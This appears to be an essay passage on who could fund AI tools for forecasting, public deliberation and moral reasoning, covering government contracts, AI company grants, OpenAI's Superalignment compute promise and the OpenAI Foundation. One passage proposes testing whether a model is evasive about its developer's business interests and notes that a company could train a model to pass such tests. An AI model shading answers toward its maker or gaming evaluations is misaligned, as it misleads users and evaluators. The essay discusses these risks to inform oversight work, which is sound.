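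A supplier could still score well by predicting emissions accurately while misjudging how much the tax changed them. Some of the questions should therefore concern policies that the government introduces by lottery. If 20 of 40 job centres, chosen at random, adopt a new training scheme, suppliers can forecast employment for both groups. The actual difference between the groups estimates the scheme's effect, and the government can score suppliers on how closely they predicted it. No government will assign a carbon tax by lottery, so accurate forecasts for job centres would be only indirect evidence that a supplier can estimate a tax's effect.

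The last term is when payment falls due. The government could pay $4,000 on delivery and the bonus when the outcome is known. A start-up that needs a 15% annual return would value $16,000 due in three years at about $10,500, or about $4,000 if it were due in ten. Three years is therefore near the practical limit unless the government raises the bonus or pays part of it on earlier results. Because ministers may change before then, an independent body would need to hold the money from the start, much as the World Bank guaranteed payment for vaccines. Otherwise, suppliers would fear that the next government would cancel the programme. The contract should also require publication of every forecast, so that taxpayers are not paying for private advice to ministers.

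### Where payment by results breaks down

Deliberation tools have no equivalent of the independent committee that checked the vaccines. If a government paid for endorsements, suppliers would produce vague statements, and if it paid by the number of participants, they would produce short, enjoyable exercises. The government would have to wait years to judge the decision itself. Some results are easier to measure, such as whether participants know more facts about the issue afterwards or can state the other side's case. The government could pay a small bonus for these results, but a supplier that relied on them for most of its income would coach participants for the test.

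A government that buys a moral-reasoning tool cannot check its quality against a later outcome, even a distant one. The contract would have to say who judges whether a moral argument is good, and suppliers would then design their tools to satisfy those judges. If a ministry appointed the judges, the government would in effect be paying for arguments it found persuasive.

Push funding, which pays for work rather than results, suits deliberation and moral-reasoning tools better because the funder doesn't have to claim to measure their final value. A research council independent of ministers could fund several competing moral-reasoning tools. A government could fund a trial of deliberation software in a few dozen towns, paying participants for their time and evaluators regardless of their findings.

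## Spending by AI companies and their foundations

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could build a policy forecaster with their own models and give it away, whereas a government would have to contract with a supplier that builds on those models. The companies have little commercial reason to do so. But they spend some money on public purposes, and the charities and private fortunes that came from them could pay for far more than Coefficient Giving ever offered.

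### Why some writers look to the companies first

In an August 2024 Forethought essay, Finnveden argues for getting AI companies interested in these tools early, partly because they can use their best models and methods before anyone else. For example, on 6 October 2026 OpenAI published mathematical results from an internal model, according to Exame's *OpenAI destina US$ 5 milhões para estudar matemática produzida por IA* (2026). Outside developers could not have used that model to build a treaty-analysis tool.

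Finnveden also cares especially about the companies' own decisions, such as how quickly to build very powerful systems and when to release them. He thinks most of the risk that AI seizes power comes from "unforced errors", since nearly all powerful people want to prevent it but many underestimate the danger. If he expected people to have well-calibrated beliefs about this risk, he would cut his estimate of it by more than half. Someone who thinks the main problem is competition between companies would expect less from better advice, because a leader can understand the danger and still fear that a rival will go first.

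Finnveden would therefore like AI companies to start forecasting projects in-house. Developers would then work beside the people who need the forecasts. That might have helped the creator of Google's Gleangen prediction market, who offered managers answers to the wrong questions. If outside tools later fell behind, the companies would already have people working on the problem. An outside group could also consult company staff from the start and ask for special access to models later. Finnveden's main worry in 2024 was that the technology was too weak to help much. This matters less now that AI forecasters roughly match professionals on questions about events a few months ahead.

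### Whose interests the tool serves

A tool builder's incentives could affect the tool through thousands of small design decisions, as Forethought points out, and through choices about price and access. If a ministry asked an AI company's policy tool whether developers should pay for the damage their models cause, the tool could make only true statements yet put the cost to industry first and the benefit to victims last. This could happen without anyone at the company ordering it, because the employees who judge whether a draft answer is balanced work for a business that such a law would affect.

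A company could also keep its best forecasting tool for itself. Forethought worries that whoever has the best tools could use them to gain money or political influence, and then use that to stay ahead. Finnveden would want AI companies, governments and opposition parties to get very powerful tools at about the same time, so that each could check the others.

As a compromise, Forethought proposes that smaller organisations evaluate the tools that companies build, and Finnveden's essay suggests what they could test. An evaluator could check whether a model contradicts itself when talking to different audiences, or becomes evasive about topics that affect its developer's business. To check for evasiveness, it could ask the model about liability for AI developers and then for drug makers, matching the facts as closely as possible. At $8 an answer, 1,000 such pairs would cost $16,000, plus grading.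 The evaluator could also test whether people answer questions on a subject better or worse after discussing it with the model.

This division of labour is sensible for tools sold to the public. It works less well for a model a company uses only internally, such as one that advises its executives on when to release a product, because outsiders can test it only if the company gives them access. A company that knows the test can also train its model to pass it. Evaluators need an income that does not depend on the companies they evaluate.

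### Asking the public how AI should behave

AI companies have spent some money on deliberation, mostly to consult people about the companies' own products. In 2023 OpenAI's nonprofit offered ten grants of $100,000 for experiments with democratic ways to decide what rules AI should follow, within legal limits, according to PulseAugur's *OpenAI launches $1M grant program for democratic AI governance experiments*. OpenAI hoped to build a more global and ambitious process from these experiments, according to the announcement quoted in TechYes' *OpenAI is offering ten $100,000 grants*.

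One of the ten went to something close to a moral reasoning tool. The Meaning Alignment Institute, a non-profit, built a chatbot that asked people how ChatGPT should respond to someone facing a hard choice, such as whether to have an abortion. It looked for the values behind their answers, then asked other participants which values were wiser. The aim was to guide ChatGPT, but participants also had to think about what they valued and why.

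OpenAI followed up in January 2024 by saying it would form a team to collect public input and build that input into its models. In August 2025 it published a survey of more than 1,000 people, compared their views with its written rules for ChatGPT, and changed some of the rules. This work went beyond publicity, but it was far from a democratic process because OpenAI chose the questions and decided which answers to act on.

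In August 2026, OpenAI's *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* (2026) announced a new round of grants for 14 outside projects on economic opportunity and society's resilience to AI. Semafor reported that the projects share $1 million in cash and up to $1 million in credits for OpenAI's models. The cash averages about $71,000 per project. More than 400 people and organisations applied. At least one project looks like an epistemic application. Researchers at Yonsei University in South Korea will use AI to analyse parliamentary records and assess how well the National Assembly oversees the government, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI partners with Yonsei University for advanced AI research* (2026). The projects last six months, which is too short to show whether better information about parliament changes how anyone votes.

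Anthropic's main experiment of this kind was Collective Constitutional AI, which it ran with the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project in 2023. About 1,000 Americans used Polis to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot. Anthropic turned the popular ones into a written constitution and trained a small model on it. About half of this constitution overlapped with Anthropic's own. The model was about as capable as one trained on Anthropic's constitution and showed less bias in tests about social groups. In 2024, Anthropic added one principle informed by this work to Claude's training, that the model should be understanding of people with disabilities and accessible to them. In January 2026, it replaced its list of principles with a long document drafted by its staff.

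Anthropic has continued to research AI's effects on society, including through its Economic Index. According to press reports in late 2025, its societal-impacts team had nine people, in a company of more than 2,000. In December 2025 it released Anthropic Interviewer, which uses Claude to conduct interviews, and tested it with 1,250 professionals. The tool helps Anthropic learn what people think of AI, but the people interviewed do not hear from one another.

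Google has gone further in building tools to help other people work through disagreements. Besides the Habermas Machine, it has released Sensemaker, free software from its Jigsaw unit that uses language models to sort and summarise thousands of public comments. In 2025 Bowling Green, Kentucky, used Sensemaker with Polis to ask residents about the city's future, and nearly 8,000 took part. But such support can end. Google plans to shut down Perspective, an older Jigsaw product, after 2026. Perspective has scored online comments for abusiveness since 2017, and newspapers have used it for free to moderate discussions. The shutdown may be justified because general models can now do much of the same work, but newspapers that built their moderation around Perspective have to replace it.

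| Project | Published size | Status |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, democratic input grants, 2023 | $1 million | Pilot, followed by an internal team |
| OpenAI, survey on ChatGPT's rules, 2025 | Over 1,000 participants | One exercise that changed some rules |
| OpenAI, policy grants, 2026 | $1 million, plus up to $1 million in credits | Pilot |
| Anthropic, Collective Constitutional AI, 2023 | About 1,000 participants | Pilot |
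| Anthropic, societal-impacts team | Nine people in late 2025 | Continuing team |
| Google Jigsaw, Sensemaker | Not published | Free software |
| Google Jigsaw, Perspective | Not published | Free product, closing after 2026 |

OpenAI offered the same $1 million in cash in 2026 as in 2023, although its business had become many times larger.

### Forecasting for the company's own decisions

Less is public about the tools AI companies use to inform their own decisions, apart from Google's internal prediction markets. Anthropic set up the Anthropic Institute in March 2026 to bring together its research on AI's effects, and said it was starting a group there to forecast AI progress. It did not disclose the group's budget.

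A company has good commercial reasons to forecast some things. Anthropic's computing contracts average roughly $105 billion a year until 2030, so if better demand forecasts kept it from wasting even 0.1% of that, it would save about $105 million a year. It would need no subsidy to build such a tool and would have good reason to keep it secret. A company has weaker commercial reasons to forecast whether a new model will help criminals attack hospitals, because most of the harm would fall on people outside the company.

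The second kind of forecast can also threaten someone's plans. An internal team might give a launch a 20% chance of causing a serious incident, and the executive who reads that forecast may also set the team's budget. The founder of Inkling Markets says his clients ignored similar forecasts about ordinary products. Staff at an AI company might take them more seriously, since many joined because they were worried about the risks, but a promise OpenAI made in 2023 gives reason to doubt that they would.

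### The promise of 20%

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to work out how to control AI systems more intelligent than people, and promised it "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". OpenAI disbanded the team less than a year later, after both its leaders had resigned. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites about half a dozen anonymous sources, who all said the team never received anything close to 20%. OpenAI allocated computing power every quarter and let researchers ask for more between reviews, but managers routinely refused the team's requests. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions.

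A later New Yorker investigation, summarised by Tech Brew, reported that the team got only about 1–2% of OpenAI's computing power, on its oldest hardware. It is unclear whether this broke the promise. One of Kahn's sources said nobody had told the team whether to expect 20% every year, 5% every year, or 1–2% for three years and most of the total in the fourth.

The percentage also applied only to the computing that OpenAI had secured by July 2023, and a fast-growing company soon has much more. If OpenAI had 100 units a year then and its supply doubled annually, it would have 400 units a year two years later, but the percentage would still apply only to the original 100.

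| Year | OpenAI's total | Team's share at 20 units a year | Team's share at 5 units a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 units | 20% | 5% |
| 2 | 200 units | 10% | 2.5% |
| 3 | 400 units | 5% | 1.3% |
| 4 | 800 units | 2.5% | 0.6% |

Over the four years, the team would get 5.3% of OpenAI's computing on the generous reading and 1.3% on the less generous one, though most people who heard the promise probably expected 20%. The team reportedly got 1–2% in its only year, which falls short of both readings but is consistent with the third, in which nearly all the computing comes at the end.

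In a letter to US senators in the summer of 2024, OpenAI said it was still upholding the commitment, which it said had always covered safety work across the company, not just one team. This has some support in the original announcement, where OpenAI said it expected many teams to contribute. But OpenAI promised the computing power for aligning superintelligence, which is much narrower than safety in general. The four years end in July 2027, and OpenAI has not published figures that would let outsiders check whether it is keeping the commitment.

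It is less clear that commercial pressure caused the shortage. Jan Leike, who co-led the team, wrote when he resigned that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". But several of Kahn's sources said the shortage got worse after his co-leader, Ilya Sutskever, voted to fire Sam Altman as OpenAI's chief executive and lost his influence in the company. Another said the shortage had existed from the start. Altman and Brockman also wanted safety research to rely more on testing models under development and less on theories about future ones, so they may have valued the team's work less than its leaders did.

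OpenAI's promise did little to protect the Superalignment team. A group building a moral-reasoning tool would probably be in a weaker position, since Superalignment had a co-founder in charge and worked on a problem that OpenAI called a threat to humanity. To offer more protection, a pledge would have to name the recipient, the amount and the date of each instalment, and let an outsider check the records.

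### What OpenAI has paid for since

OpenAI has since devoted a similar share of its computing to a different purpose. In August 2026, it said that new safety monitoring added about 20% to the computing it needed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*). A job that used 100 units would now use 120, so monitoring would take a sixth of the total. This is harder to cut quietly than a research team's allocation, because OpenAI would have to stop monitoring its models. But the extra computing runs the monitoring and gives researchers none for their own projects.

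Money paid to an outside body is a firmer commitment still, because the company's managers cannot take it back at the next quarterly review. In February 2026 OpenAI promised $7.5 million to the Alignment Project, a research fund created by the UK's AI Security Institute, according to Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund*. The institute chooses the projects, and OpenAI says it has no influence over the choice. The amount is small for OpenAI. CNA's *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026) reports an estimate by The Information that the company will burn $45 billion in cash that year, which is about $7.5 million every hour and a half. The money is also for making AI safe, so it does not count as dedicated funding for epistemic tools.

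OpenAI came closer to funding tools for reasoning in October, when it gave $5 million to a Simons Foundation initiative that helps mathematicians understand results produced by AI. The grant is part of a joint commitment of $15 million in money and resources with Anthropic and the foundation. A computer can confirm that each step of a proof follows from the last, but understanding why the proof matters takes separate work, according to Exame. The initiative will pay for workshops and for assessing AI-assisted results. This supports reasoning, but much of it pays for people to study what AI has produced rather than for a tool.

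### The OpenAI Foundation

The largest possible source of money is the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI. It took that name when the company restructured in October 2025. At the end of that year it held about $140.2 billion in OpenAI equity and rights to another $26.8 billion of shares, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) quotes a New York Times report that these assets exceed those of any other US charity.

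The OpenAI Foundation gave away about $41 million in 2025, or $1 for every $4,000 it owned at the end of the year. That comparison is harsh, because the foundation began the year with only about $14 million. The older nonprofit was much smaller, and its reported expenses fell from $51 million in 2018 to $3.3 million in 2019, after OpenAI created its for-profit business, according to WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026).

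Its announcements since then have been much larger. The smaller sums in this table may be part of the $1 billion, so adding them to it could count them twice.

| Announced sum | What has happened | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| $25 billion, October 2025 | No time frame | Health and resilience to AI |
| $1 billion, March 2026 | All committed by December, several hundred million dollars paid | Health, jobs, resilience and other programmes |
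| $50 million, 2025 | All awarded | Community groups, health and journalism |
| $100 million, April 2026 | Grants announced | Life sciences |
| Over $130 million, 2026 | Close to final when announced | Resilience to AI |
| $50 million, October 2026 | Awarded to 163 non-profits | Community services, arts and journalism |
| $50 million, 2026 | Call for proposals, with the Rockefeller Foundation | City services |

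*OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (凤凰网, 2026) gives the figures for the $1 billion. The OpenAI Foundation committed the money faster than it had promised, which is a better record than on the computing pledge.

Hardly any of the 2025 money can have gone to epistemic or strategic applications. OpenAI Foundation's *Update on the People-First AI Fund* lists $40.5 million in grants to 208 community organisations that December, which leaves about $500,000 of the year's total for everything else. Those organisations may spend their grants as they like, so one could in principle build a deliberation tool. The closest grant in the fund's second wave is for training local journalists to use AI. The 2026 fund also supports local journalism, according to OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026). The stated aim of the Rockefeller Foundation partnership is to improve city services, though a city might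 use some of the money to consult residents.

The resilience programme could more easily fund these tools, although none of the four areas chosen for its first grants is forecasting, collective decision-making or moral reasoning. Zaremba lists the four in *Resilience in the age of AI*: engineered pandemics, cyberattacks, the safety of AI models, and AI's effects on young people. He includes truthfulness in model safety and wants independent institutions to evaluate it, which is close to what Forethought proposes. The essay's acknowledgements include Divya Siddarth, a co-founder of the group that ran the public-input experiment with Anthropic, so the foundation has access to people who know the field.

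Public input received a much larger share of the OpenAI nonprofit's grants when the nonprofit had less money. OpenAI reported $2.64 million in grants in its tax filing for 2023. If the nonprofit paid all ten democratic-input grants that year, they made up about 38% of the total. The filing also names Duke University, whose moral-AI project would add about $333,000 if OpenAI paid it in equal instalments. The same instalment would have been about 4% of the $7.61 million OpenAI reported for 2024. If the foundation gave 1% of its current $1 billion to such tools, it would provide $10 million, the most Coefficient Giving planned to spend on its call.

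Such grants would raise a further conflict of interest. If the foundation paid for an evaluation that found ChatGPT less truthful than its rivals, and OpenAI's value fell by 1%, the foundation's equity would lose about $1.4 billion, more than it has promised to give away in a year. The foundation's board also controls OpenAI. The attorneys general of California and Delaware attached oversight conditions when they approved the restructuring, and acknowledged concerns about conflicts of interest and the board's independence, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy. An evaluator could accept the money more safely if it came as a single multi-year grant that gave the foundation no right to see the results first.

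### Giving by founders and early investors

People who grew rich from AI companies can donate their money without asking a company's managers. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in January 2026 that he and the other co-founders had pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. He added that employees had pledged shares worth billions of dollars, and that Anthropic would match those donations. In 2024, Altman and his husband signed the Giving Pledge, a public but legally non-binding promise to donate most of their fortune.

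None of these pledges reserves a share for epistemic or strategic applications. Even a tiny share would matter because the field is so small. If one co-founder held shares worth $10 billion, 0.1% of the promised 80% would be $8 million. But much of this wealth is in Anthropic shares that are hard to sell until the company goes public, and the pledge includes no timetable for giving.

Two early investors in Anthropic already support the field. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, has supplied much of Coefficient Giving's money, and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, funds the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Their grants belong in the totals for philanthropy, and counting them again as company money would overstate the field's funding. These grants also complicate Forethought's compromise, because an evaluator that turned down money from AI companies but took a grant from one of these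 funders would still depend on a donor who had invested in Anthropic.
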